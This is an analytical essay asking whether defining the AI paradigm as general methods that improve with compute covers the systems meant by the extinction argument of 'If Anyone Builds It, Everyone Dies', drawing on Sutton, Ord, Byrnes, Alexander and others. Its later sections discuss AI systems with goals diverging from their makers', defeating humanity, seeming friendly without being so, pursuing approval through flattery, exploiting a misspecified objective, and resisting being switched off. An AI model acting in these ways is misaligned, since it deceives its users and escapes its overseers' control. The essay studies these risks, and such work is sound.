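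Go also has the features that Rogers says language lacks. Its rules are known, a computer can play any number of games, and every game has a clear winner. AlphaGo could surpass the human players it first learned from because playing against itself gave it unlimited reliable feedback. The case therefore supports Patel on mathematics and programming, where a machine can often check the answers, but gives little guidance about subjects where it cannot.

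### How far reinforcement learning has scaled

If reinforcement learning is to carry language models past the limits of human text, it matters how much they improve for a given amount of compute. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord estimated this from charts that OpenAI had published for o1 and o3, two models trained to reason at length before answering. On AIME, a mathematics competition, o1's score rose from about 20 to 80 per cent when it used 100 times as much compute to answer. The same increase in compute for reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33 to 66 per cent. The second slope is about half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so going from 20 to 80 per cent through reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times as much compute. The chart for o3 fits that estimate, with a rise from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase.

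Ord then compared this with pretraining. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each new model used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Earlier estimates suggest that achieving a similar improvement by letting a model think for longer takes about 1,000 times as much compute per answer. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases, the same improvement takes about a million times as much reinforcement learning compute. Ord attributes this inefficiency to how little the model learns from each reward. Per unit of training compute, reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information as predicting the next token.

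Early gains nevertheless added little to the cost of training, because developers began with so little reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning costs 1 per cent as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the cost of pretraining. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining. Ord thought the leading companies were nearing this point.

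These figures are rough because OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes of the o1 charts and the comparison with pretraining combines several uncertain estimates. Better training methods could also change the slope. More importantly for the definition, Ord argues that further improvement takes an enormous amount of compute, not that it stops. A method that needs a million times as much compute to advance by one generation still improves with compute. By that standard, reinforcement learning on language models belongs to the paradigm, even if nobody can afford to scale it much further. Ord also found that most of the gain came from letting models make good use of longer chains of reasoning. This shifts compute from training to use, but the definition, as worded, counts both.

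Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave Patel a related view in November 2025. He divided recent AI history into an age of research from about 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from about 2020 to 2025. In the second period, companies knew that pretraining would give better results if they added compute and data in the right proportions, which made it a low-risk investment. But the data are finite, and Sutskever did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, so he thought the field was returning to research, "just with big computers". He considered the most fundamental problem to be that models generalise dramatically worse than people do.

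Some listeners took this to mean that scaling was over. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that Sutskever clarified three days later that scaling the current approach would keep bringing improvements, but "something important" would still be missing. He therefore accepts that today's methods improve with compute but denies that this improvement will be enough. His account of the earlier age of research fits the broad definition fairly well. The experiments that introduced the transformer used at most 64 GPUs of the kind available in 2017, and the design became dominant after developers tried it at increasingly large scales. A new idea could follow the same course and still count as a general method that improves with compute.

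Progress has continued since then. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, was 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, close to Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since September 2024. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of the set. These results rule out an early plateau but do not show how much of the gain came from compute.

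In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes part of the improvement on benchmarks to the billions of dollars that companies have spent on experts. Doctors, scientists and others write questions in their own fields and answer them, explaining their reasoning. If Millidge is right, compute and the human knowledge supplied to models have grown together, and we can't tell from a rising benchmark score how much each contributed.

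### A strict and a loose reading

The disagreement is about what may grow along with compute. On a strict reading of the definition, a method qualifies only if its results keep improving as developers add compute and hold the human contribution fixed. Pretraining fails this test in the long run because its error levels off once the supply of text is fixed, like the general method with a floor in the invented example. AlphaZero passes for as long as more self-play makes it stronger. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems falls between them, since a model can make endless attempts at each problem but people have to provide the problems, or at least a way of generating and checking them. A language model built with both pretraining and this kind of reinforcement learning would therefore meet the strict definition only in part.

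A definition of the current paradigm would be odd if it excluded the main stage of training in current systems. An extinction argument that used the strict reading would apply more clearly to the agents Sutton hopes to build than to the language models that companies already sell. Its defenders would need a further reason to think that language models behave like systems within the paradigm before they could treat evidence about one as evidence about the other.

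The strict reading is also hard to reconcile with Sutton's own plans. Javed says that agents that learn from experience should encounter human culture and learn from it, presumably including its writing. If any dependence on human writing disqualified a method, it would disqualify those agents too. Anyone who holds the strict reading therefore has to distinguish systems that can learn from human text when they encounter it from systems that stop improving without it, and that is a difference of degree.

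Language models easily meet the definition if it is read loosely, so that human data count as a resource like compute and a method belongs to the paradigm if it improves when both increase. But Sutton's argument depends on the price of computation falling exponentially, and the cost of a doctor's time does not fall that way. A method that needs both compute and human data will eventually improve only as fast as people can supply the data.

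The loose reading could also include too much. An expert system, too, gets better when its owners pay more specialists to write rules. To exclude it, the loose reading has to rely on the word "general" and on the difference between examples and instructions. Specialists who write rules decide how the program will reach its answers, while people who write examples for a language model leave that to the training procedure, which is the same whether the examples are about tax law or chemistry.

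This is also the difference that matters to Yudkowsky and Soares. Their worry about systems that are "grown, not crafted" applies equally whether a network learned from human text or from its own games. That is a good reason to use the loose reading when defining the paradigm for their argument, even though it differs from what Sutton now says his lesson means.

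## Which possible future AI systems would the definition include?

On the loose reading, the compute definition covers today's language models, but Yudkowsky and Soares intend their argument to apply well beyond those. In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they wrote the book to warn about superintelligence, not language models in particular, and they are not sure that language models are the shortest route to it. They discuss language models because that approach currently works and because studying it shows how little anyone understands the resulting systems. They expect researchers to keep getting around obstacles, if necessary with new architectures. For example, people used to object that a language model thinks in a single pass, but models now write long chains of reasoning that they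 then review and extend.

The supplement traces the danger to the same source as the book. *Why does gradient descent matter?* says that when people demand a new ability from an AI system, no engineer chooses the solution. The supplement also says that intelligence is "probably" understandable in principle, which allows for the possibility of a superintelligence whose makers know how it works. The intended scope is therefore wide but not unlimited, and it does not quite match the compute definition, which sets no condition about understanding.

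The compute definition is attractive because it seems to cover nearly all the AI that anyone is likely to build. We can check this claim against the main candidates.

### Seven candidates

Larger language models with more reinforcement learning are the easiest to include, since both stages of their training are general learning methods. Sutton's agents are almost as easy, although Oak Lab's target of running a trillion parameters on 20 watts might suggest a retreat from heavy computation. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, Javed admitted that the target is impossible with current technology, because just storing that many parameters would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton defended the target by appealing to Moore's law. If efficiency doubles every 18 months, it improves about a hundredfold in ten years, so an agent that needs 2,000 watts today would need 20 by then. Over five years, the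 lower end of the range they gave, efficiency would improve only tenfold.

The plan therefore depends on computation getting cheaper, as Sutton's lesson does. He also says the lesson never ruled out "fancy algorithms", as long as they scale with computation. He and his colleagues have published one such algorithm, continual backpropagation, which puts a generate-and-test search inside a learning system. It keeps adding new units with random weights to a neural network, and ordinary training then determines which of them are useful.

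Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, does not think anyone will reach human-level AI just by scaling up language models. In *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, the news site Transformer describes his alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). While a language model predicts the next word, JEPA compresses visual or audio input into an abstract summary and predicts at that level. LeCun wants to combine it with a second system that acts and learns from the consequences. The result would be a world model, which lets an agent simulate an action's effects before taking it. A robot running one version, V-JEPA 2, moved unfamiliar objects on command.

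World models differ from language models but still rely on scaling. The head of Odyssey, a start-up in the field, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They will need far more data to improve as much as language models have. The most useful data are first-person videos of ordinary tasks, so companies pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. These videos are human input, like the text used to train language models, but they are harder to collect.

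Systems that combine neural networks with symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates explicit concepts according to rules, are harder to classify. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, favours such hybrids, and answers the title question of *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* with "Probably so". Some hybrids clearly scale. For example, a language model that writes proofs for a proof checker can use any amount of compute because nobody has to extend the checker's rules. A hybrid that needed people to keep writing new concepts and rules by hand would improve only as fast as they worked.

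Even for an existing hybrid system, it can be hard to tell which part produces the results. Unreasonable Labs, a start-up that combines language models with symbolic procedures, says that an engineer asked its platform to design a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and that the platform proposed a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. A writer and an editor at Transformer then gave the problem to an ordinary language model, Claude Opus 4.8, which produced a similar design. It looked passable to them, though neither is an expert.

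Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects superintelligence to come from "brain-like" AI, which would use the same algorithmic tricks as the human brain. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he classes it as a kind of machine learning, based on scaled-up learning algorithms, and distinguishes it from whole brain emulation. Extra compute would make an emulated person think faster and make it possible to run more copies, but, as Chalmers argued, a more accurate emulation may not be more intelligent. An emulation therefore improves with compute if the measure is how much work it does in a day, but may not if the measure is the hardest problem it can solve given unlimited time.

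The definition most clearly excludes expert systems. In the 1970s, researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The program lacked any expertise that the doctors could not put into words. A faster computer would apply the same rules and reach the same diagnosis sooner.

| Candidate | Does the definition include it? | Reason |
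|---|---|---|
| Larger language models with more reinforcement learning | Yes, on the loose reading | Both stages are general learning methods, but pretraining also needs more human text |
| Sutton's continually learning agents | Yes, even on the strict reading, if they can keep improving without human text | They gather their own data, so compute can grow while the human contribution stays fixed |
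| LeCun's world models | Yes, on the loose reading | They learn by a general method, but much of the data comes from people |
| Marcus's hybrids | It depends on the symbolic part | Fixed rules, or rules the system finds for itself, do not stop it scaling; a constant need for new hand-written rules does |
| Byrnes's brain-like AI | Yes, if it works as he expects | It is a general learning algorithm that should improve with more neurons and more speed |
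| Whole brain emulation | Doubtful | Compute provides speed and copies, but not clearly better thinking |
| Hand-written expert systems | No | Extra compute applies the same rules faster |

Only expert systems clearly fall outside the definition, and hardly anyone now expects to reach superintelligence with those. The definition covers most of what well-funded researchers are pursuing. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion, and so has Ineffable Intelligence, where Sutton's former student David Silver hopes to reach superintelligence through experience and play, without imitating human data. But these are current proposals, mostly from people who learned the field while scalable methods were outperforming the alternatives, so we can't tell from them what someone might discover in thirty years.

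### Byrnes's case for a different kind of AI

Byrnes's view is a useful test of the definition because he shares much of Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism but does not think language models will lead to superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models lack it. He thinks developers try to make up for this with enormous amounts of compute and engineering, and he does not expect that to be enough.

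Byrnes cites the human cortex as evidence that such a core exists. He regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings and consists of about 100 million repeating units. Its design has to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes that also specifies the rest of the body. Little evolution separates us from chimpanzees, yet the same human brain design produced farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

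He expects this algorithm to need very little compute. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run an AI system at human level and human speed, and could also train one from scratch. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the compute used for the largest language models in 2022, or less. By his figure for GPT-4, a thousandth is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. He bases the estimate on his opinions about which computations the brain performs, and he does not defend it in the post.

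Byrnes also thinks that very little research separates the first impressive version from superintelligence, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. He says AI 2027 puts the equivalent gap at millions of person-years. He argues that language models became useful early because they could imitate human text, whereas brain-like AI would have to work out almost everything for itself, as AlphaZero did. It would attract little attention until it could do things that language models could not, and by then most of the hard problems would be solved. Developers could add neurons, increase the speed and make copies that share what they learn. Byrnes expects the method to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in at most two years, and he would not be surprised if this happened in a single training run. In 2025 he guessed that the new method would arrive in 5 to 25 years.

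Several steps in Byrnes's argument are open to challenge. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs in potentially very profitable technologies are rare. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* also quotes Beren Millidge's view that machine learning has already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". If Millidge is right, the cortex may be weaker evidence for an undiscovered method than Byrnes thinks. And a method with a simple core may still take a long time to perfect. The basic idea of a language model takes a few pages to explain, but turning it into today's systems took years.

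Earlier and weaker versions of brain-like AI would probably be useful too, especially if developers combined them with language models, which would make progress more gradual. Evolution must have built the brain through changes that were each worth keeping. Byrnes replies that the cortex is the essential part and that language model developers already know about the other useful components, such as learning from prediction errors. If he is right about the cortex, that would explain why partial copies achieve little.

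### Why evidence from language models may not carry over

If Byrnes is right, two methods can both belong to the paradigm and have very different implications for safety. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he thinks 99 per cent of the explanation for a language model's competent behaviour is that a human would have produced similar output in that situation. Pretraining turns the observation that the next letter is "a" directly into the behaviour of writing "a". People learn differently. We predict sounds when we hear someone speak, but we speak by moving muscles, and we imitate others only when we want to.

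He illustrates the 99 per cent with a partly invented example, in which a randomly initialised model has a 10^−50 probability of correctly proving some difficult theorem. Pretraining raises this to 0.1 per cent, training on human or AI feedback to 1 per cent, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems to 30 per cent. Pretraining therefore contributes 47 of the total increase of about 49.5 factors of ten, which is about 95 per cent rather than 99. His point still holds, but he acknowledges that it would weaken if reinforcement learning came to account for much more of what these models can do.

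Byrnes accepts that the decent behaviour of today's language models is some evidence that they are not secretly plotting. The models inherited this behaviour from human writing, in which people who act kindly are seldom hiding a ruthless plan. Brain-like AI would not inherit behaviour this way. If it saw a man queue for ice cream, it would learn that queueing leads to ice cream, but this would not make it want to queue or care about the man. Its wants would come from a reward function that programmers wrote. Nobody yet knows how to write one that makes kindness rewarding for its own sake, so Byrnes expects such a system to be kind only while that serves its other goals.

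Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who now heads Convergent Research, made a similar point to Transformer, though he is more optimistic. He thinks that training on human text gives language models values close enough to ours for developers to adjust, and that we may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising these models first. Neither man has a brain-like system to observe, so both are reasoning from how the training would work. Byrnes still holds that recent progress in AI does not resolve the problem, according to a summary in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*.

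The compute definition can include both language models and brain-like AI, but it gives no reason to expect them to behave alike. This affects how far anyone can test the extinction argument on existing systems, because applying the results to other kinds of AI requires a separate argument that they are similar.

### Can a method "leverage" compute if it needs very little?

The definition sets no minimum amount of computation, so it would include a learning algorithm that runs on a gaming card. Suppose that one method reaches human level with a million units of compute and another with a single unit, and that each then halves its remaining error whenever its compute increases 32-fold. The definition treats them alike, although the second is far more dangerous in practice because its developers could give it a million times more compute than it needs to match a person.

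Brain-like AI would satisfy the definition, but it fits awkwardly with Sutton's explanation of progress, in which general methods succeed because much more compute becomes available. If a gaming card is enough, researchers have had the necessary hardware for years and have been missing an idea.

Although the definition is in terms of compute, governments might not be able to monitor the paradigm by watching large data centers. Byrnes expects that once the new method is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence. A legal threshold set in FLOP could miss nearly all of them, even though they would all be using a method that the definition includes.

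### Alexander's family tree

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, responds to people who say that language models can never become AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person in all areas), that AGI needs a new paradigm, and that it is therefore too far off to worry about. He is willing to grant the first two claims but disputes the third.

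He arranges past discoveries as a family tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a network with several layers of units) from 1967, modern deep learning from 2010 and the transformer from 2017. Training on human feedback followed in 2022 and long chains of reasoning in 2024. He then asks how recent a common ancestor AGI and today's language models are likely to share. He thinks AGI will very probably use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. Even the sceptics usually think the field went wrong no earlier than the transformer. LeCun thinks the first AGI may come from another kind of deep learning, and Marcus expects deep learning to contribute part of it.

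Alexander uses "paradigm" to mean something much closer to a recipe than to everything that scales with compute. Most of his new paradigms would be new branches within the compute definition, so his tree supports the claim about which systems the definition covers, at least for those that descend from deep learning.

Alexander estimates when the next branch will appear using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so he expects to wait nine more years for an advance as large, and 16 years for one as large as deep learning. He gives the first a 25 per cent chance of arriving within about three years, and the second the same chance within about five.

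These figures are consistent with a simple version of the law, in which the probability of waiting more than s further years is t/(t + s) if t years have passed since the last advance. This probability is one half when s = t, which gives medians of 9 and 16 years, and three quarters when s = t/3, which gives 3 and 5.3 years. The formula also gives a 25 per cent chance of waiting more than 27 years for the smaller advance and more than 48 for the larger. Alexander considers the law's estimates an upper bound on the delay, because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly and AI systems will soon contribute to the work.

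The formula assumes that the time since the last advance is a good guide to the time until the next. If advances instead arrive at random at a steady rate, the length of the wait so far doesn't affect how much longer it will last. Seven years separated deep learning from the transformer on Alexander's list, and an average gap of seven years implies a 35 per cent chance of another such advance within three years. The gap before deep learning was 43 years, which implies only about an 11 per cent chance of another advance on that scale within five years. Under this assumption, his estimate for the smaller advance stays fairly similar, but his estimate for the larger one falls by more than half. Both methods base each estimate on a single interval, which is very little data.

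Alexander's conclusion also depends on the next advance as large as the transformer being the one AGI requires, and it might not be. If the chance that it is the right one is only 50 per cent, and each later candidate takes years to appear, the 25 per cent drops to about 12.5 per cent. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50 per cent, and two would take longer to find than one.

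Alexander's second argument does not depend on these estimates. He says that in the past, new paradigms have let scaling continue once the old one could no longer turn compute into results efficiently. As long as language models keep improving, leading companies have little reason to risk anything else. If progress stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have. He then expects scaling to resume from where it stopped, at the same rate. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but most of that time went into scaling up, and the large computers needed for that now exist.

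Javed's experience suggests the switch would be harder. He told Sequoia Capital that results from a new kind of algorithm will almost certainly get worse before they get better, and that large laboratories are too committed to their products to accept this. A stall would weaken that commitment, but it would not make an immature method ready within months. The billions now going to LeCun, Silver and others make it more likely that some alternative will be further along when a stall comes.

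The weakest claim is that progress would resume at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues measured a faster fall in error with compute after the switch from the LSTM to the transformer. Byrnes expects a far more abrupt change that would make the old curves useless for prediction. Sutton's lesson implies that successful new methods will scale, but not that they will all scale equally fast.

### When AI systems do the research

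Marblestone also mentions that scaled-up language models might invent a new paradigm, although he does not expect this soon. This possibility leads to the hardest case for the compute definition, which Patel put to Sutton in their 2025 interview. Patel reads the lesson as a comparison of growth rates. Careful design by human researchers works, but their number grows slowly while compute grows exponentially. Once AI systems can do research, the number of researchers will grow in proportion to compute. It might then make sense to have millions of AI researchers write elaborate programs by hand, in the style of old-fashioned AI.

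Suppose a hand-written program makes half as many errors each time its programmers do four times as much work. If the programmers are human, cheaper compute doesn't affect the errors. If they are AI systems whose number grows in proportion to compute, and compute doubles every two years, the errors halve every four years. An expert system built this way would keep improving as available compute grew, so the table would lose its clearest exclusion. The definition would no longer have a contrast class, meaning a set of systems that it rules out.

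Sutton resisted the premise at first. He said that if AGI already exists, "we're done", and that if the AI researchers are not superhuman, the knowledge they contribute will not be either. He also cited AlphaZero's advantage over AlphaGo. Patel answered that there are degrees of superhuman ability, and that better architectures can raise a system from one degree to the next. Sutton then cheerfully gave up the general claim. He said the lesson is an observation about 70 years of history and "doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years".

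That is a reasonable position for a historian of the field, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to use the lesson as a definition. They could keep hand-written programs outside the definition by counting only the compute used to train or run the finished system, and not the compute its designers used. But developers already train language models partly on data that other models generate, and it would be arbitrary to ignore the compute used to train and run those other models.

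The alternative is to treat the whole research process as the method. AI researchers who propose many designs, test them and keep the best are carrying out a very general search. On this view, everything they produce belongs to the paradigm, even a program whose authors could explain the purpose of every line.

Such a program would not be "grown" in the sense that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. Whether it would be safer depends on whether humans could understand it, since AIs might write code that only they understand. Sutton, who is hopeful about this, told Patel that we are entering an age of design, in which people will understand how the intelligences they create work, and those intelligences will design others. If he is right, the compute definition would still include some systems that no longer meet the book's condition about understanding.

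Patel's scenario begins with AI that came from general methods, so the definition includes those first systems. If one of them were already a superintelligence that could kill everyone, it would not matter how its successors were made. But if the first systems are AI researchers only about as capable as people, and superintelligence comes later from programs they write by hand, then whether the definition includes it depends on whether the researchers' own compute counts.

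## Which steps of the extinction argument follow from general methods and computation alone?

If a system meets the compute definition, a general method produced it and more compute would improve it. The extinction argument requires much more. We can split Yudkowsky and Soares's version into five premises: AI will become far more capable than humans (capability); its makers will not understand how it works, because they grew it by training (opacity); it will have goals (goals); those goals will differ from the ones its makers intended (divergence); and a far more capable system with such goals would defeat humanity (defeat).

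The book's thesis begins with "if", so it assumes capability rather than asserting it, and it gives people a reason to worry only if that assumption is true.

| Premise | Does it follow from general methods and compute? | Does it follow from learning? | Does it follow from gradient descent on large networks? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | In part: results improve, but perhaps not past the human level | No | No, though the best evidence comes from here | No floor near the human level, and affordable compute |
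| Opacity | No | Only when the system learns more than anyone can read | Yes, at present | Research on the inner workings of networks stays behind |
| Goals | No | No | No | Training or search for success over many steps, and people who want such systems |
| Divergence | No | It becomes possible | It becomes possible | A reason to expect harmful goals, and a failure to correct them |
| Defeat | Slightly: software is easy to copy and speed up | No | No | Access to physical means, and weak defences |

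### Capability

The definition partly supports the capability step, because the results of every method in the paradigm improve with compute. But a method whose results approached a limit at human level would satisfy the definition and never produce a superintelligence. The capability step therefore also requires that some method in the paradigm has no such limit and that somebody can afford enough compute to get well past human performance.

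Yudkowsky and Soares do not derive this from a property of any method. In Kraus's summary, they argue that AI executives plan to build superintelligence and expect to profit from it, that AI systems could speed up AI research, and that no law of physics keeps silicon minds inferior to biological ones. These reasons would apply to hand-written programs too. In *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI when they don't even understand intelligence?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they add that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding it. That is good evidence that a process without understanding can produce human-level intelligence, but it doesn't show that such a process can get much further, or do so at a price a company could pay.

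Most of the evidence that more compute keeps improving AI comes from large neural networks. Transformer reports little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, but it is discussing language models. Scott Alexander predicts in Astral Codex Ten that a new approach would take over if scaling did stop working, and he bases this on the history of neural networks. Neither claim extends to every general method.

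### A search program with a written objective

A program that plans a delivery van's route through 20 stops can use a general method that improves with compute. Its programmers write a one-line objective, which is to minimize the number of minutes driven plus 30 for every parcel delivered late. The program generates possible orders of the stops, uses a road map to score each one, and keeps the best. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, so extra compute keeps helping for a long time. With a different objective, the same procedure could schedule hospital shifts.

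The programmers cannot predict which route the van program will choose, or they would not need it. AI Frontiers similarly notes that we can trust the chess engine Stockfish to beat any human, although we don't know which moves it will play. But the programmers know exactly what the van program is trying to do, and they can explain any choice by printing the scores. Large-scale search does not produce the opacity that matters to Yudkowsky and Soares, which is ignorance of what a system is trying to do and how it decides.

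Learning by itself doesn't make a system opaque either. A straight line fitted to house prices is learned from data, and anyone can read the two numbers that describe it. But such a simple model soon stops improving. A learner that keeps getting better at a complicated task has to store more and more of what it finds, and eventually no person can read it all. So learning and scaling together push towards opacity, even without neural networks.

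Gradient descent, which automatically adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error, has produced the opacity we can observe in large networks today. The supplement's page on gradient descent explains that engineers write readable code for the machinery that grows an AI system, while the AI itself is the resulting mass of numbers. According to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, experts who say they understand AI usually mean that they understand the process of growing it. Kraus, who is less pessimistic, also calls modern chatbots fundamentally opaque but acknowledges progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside them. Defining the paradigm can't settle whether that research will catch up, because that is a forecast.

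The van program is a weaker counterexample to divergence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a hostile response to the book, quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares describe three ways a system may diverge from what its makers intend. The makers may train it to do something other than what they think they are asking for. It may develop motivations that differ from what it was trained to do. It may also satisfy those motivations in unexpected ways once it has more power.

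The van program's motivation cannot differ from its objective, because the program calculates the objective directly. But the programmers can still write the wrong objective. Theirs penalises late parcels but not undelivered ones, so if the program may skip stops, its best plan is to leave the van in the depot, which gives a penalty of zero. The mistake is visible in the one line of code, although people may not notice it until they see the plan.

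Greater power can also cause trouble without any training. Alexander's review of the book for Astral Codex Ten describes Mink, an invented chatbot whose makers train it to maximise users' engagement. In the simplest version of the story, Mink becomes superintelligent, puts people in cages and forces them to chat all day. Mink's goal in this version is exactly the one its makers trained it to have, so a search program with the same abilities and the same goal written in by hand would do the same. In a more complicated version, Mink ends up preferring angry conversations, for no reason anyone could have foreseen, and only that kind of divergence from the intended goal depends on training.

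A defender of the book can reply that no program like this could become generally capable unless it learned. The van program works because people gave it a road map, just as they gave a chess program the rules. In his interview with Patel, Sutton lists four parts of an agent: a policy that chooses actions, a value function that predicts how well things will go in the long run, a perception component that builds a description of the current situation, and a transition model that predicts what each action will lead to. Since he holds that an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world, a general agent would need to learn its transition model, and probably its perception component too.

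This is a strong reply on opacity, because those learned parts would be as hard to read as today's networks. It is weaker on divergence, because a designer could still write the goal by hand and let the system learn the rest. Sutton calls the reward function "arbitrary", with examples such as winning for a chess program and perhaps nuts for a squirrel. But a written goal has to refer to something. In the van program, "late" compares two clock times. If programmers want a rule about people or harm, they first have to find which of the billions of learned numbers represent those concepts. Even with a handwritten goal, an agent might choose actions using a learned value function, which only estimates future reward and may be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

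The reply also makes opacity and much of divergence depend on learning, in which case "general methods" is too broad a description of what is dangerous. And it relies on a prediction about what general capability requires, to which Patel's millions of AI researchers writing programs by hand might one day produce a counterexample.

### Where goals come from

Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" in a modest sense. Kraus reports that they say Stockfish wants to win because it defends its pieces, lays traps and takes advantage of openings. By that standard the van program wants low scores. Search can produce goals in this sense as easily as learning can, and gradient descent does not always produce them, since a network trained to label photographs pursues no goal. Whether a system has such goals depends on whether its success requires steering towards an outcome over many steps, which is why Yudkowsky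 and Soares say that training a mind to succeed is training it to want.

Sutton reaches a similar conclusion by definition. He adopts the computer scientist John McCarthy's view that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, so anything without goals is not intelligent. On this view, every superintelligence has goals, whatever method produced it. But Sutton also denies that predicting the next token is a real goal, because the prediction doesn't influence which token comes next. His position therefore gives us reason to doubt that a language model that has only been pretrained has goals.

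The extinction argument needs more than goals in the modest sense. The van program would not resist being switched off, because it searches only through possible orders of stops. A dangerous system would need goals about the wider world, a way of representing its own place in it, and the ability to plan over long periods. Kraus notes that companies are already trying to build agents that act more independently, because such agents might be profitable. This incentive comes from the market and would exist for any method that worked.

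Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think that today's main technique may have been slow to produce deep planning. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page of the supplement, they consider Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta with 126 layers. Each layer performs about four operations in sequence, so the model can take only about 500 consecutive steps before it writes a token. It can think for longer only by writing tokens and reading them back. Their "wild guess" is that the model is mostly an enormous collection of fairly shallow patterns. This guess is about models from 2024. They expect the limitation to disappear and admit that the models of 2025 were already harder to call shallow. If the guess was right, gradient descent produced a very large and opaque system whose goals were still weak.

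### The evolution analogy

The main support for divergence in trained systems is an analogy with natural selection, which Alexander calls the book's central metaphor. Evolution favoured whatever spread an organism's genes, but the people it produced want food, sex, status and many other things, and some of them use contraception or join monasteries. AI Frontiers gives the example of sweetness. Our ancestors did better if they found energy-rich food, but they evolved a liking for sweetness and no direct desire for calories. Sweetness was a reliable sign of calories in their environment, but it stopped being one once people had more control over their surroundings and could make things like sucralose, which tastes sweet and contains no energy.

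Barnett and his co-authors, who founded the AI start-up Mechanize, object that evolution had much cruder control than gradient descent has. An adult brain develops from a genome through learning from experience. Natural selection depends on how that brain behaves, but it can pass on changes only to the genome, which contains little of the information in the brain and none of what the animal learned during its life. Gradient descent uses a network's behaviour to adjust the network itself. They therefore compare evolution to training an algorithm that then trains a network. The final network would unsurprisingly have quirks that nobody could predict from the original objective, and this tells us little about what happens when developers train a network directly.

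*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the size of the human genome as about 3 billion bases, or 750 megabytes. Llama's 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a thousand times as much. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, had already described how little of a lifetime's learning evolution retains. The animals of one generation together perform many billions of learning steps, but when they die, all of that learning is lost except for a slight change in which traits are common.

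Barnett and colleagues think gradient descent is closer to how a human brain learns, because both adjust the connections that determine behaviour. They conclude that "you do get what you train for," just as we can confidently predict that a child raised in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will think so too.

This example is less helpful than it looks. Evolution gave children needs for approval and belonging, which may be part of the reason they adopt their culture's morals. A randomly initialised network has no such needs. The prediction is also reliable only because we have watched billions of children grow up, and nobody has comparable experience with artificial minds.

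Other writers compare training and evolution differently. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, argues that training a network is unlike human learning because it happens in a separate phase and uses an internet's worth of text. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the counterpart of evolution is the AI company, which designs a learning algorithm and lets it do the rest. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes that training for a particular task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection in the wild. That would fit Kraus's observation that no engineer paused evolution to run tests and make changes. Each comparison gets some feature of training right, but we can't use any of them to judge how likely divergence is, because the features that matter for that are the ones in dispute.

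Yudkowsky and Soares accept that evolution works through a small genome and gradient descent does not, but they think this makes the problem worse. They argue that our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and a handful of genes couldn't hold a complete guide to lying, so the simplest way to build an organism that looked like a good friend was to build one that really was. People also had to appear honest long before they were clever enough to work out when a lie was safe. Gradient descent has room for an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly conversation without friendliness, just as someone can predict what a drunk person will say without being drunk.

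Suppose developers train an assistant on 10,000 conversations, and in every one the user approves of the answer if and only if it really helps. A network that aims to help and a network that aims to win approval would give the same answers and have the same training error. Gradient descent can adjust every parameter, but the training error doesn't favor either network. The two would behave differently only when the assistant met users who prefer flattery to help.

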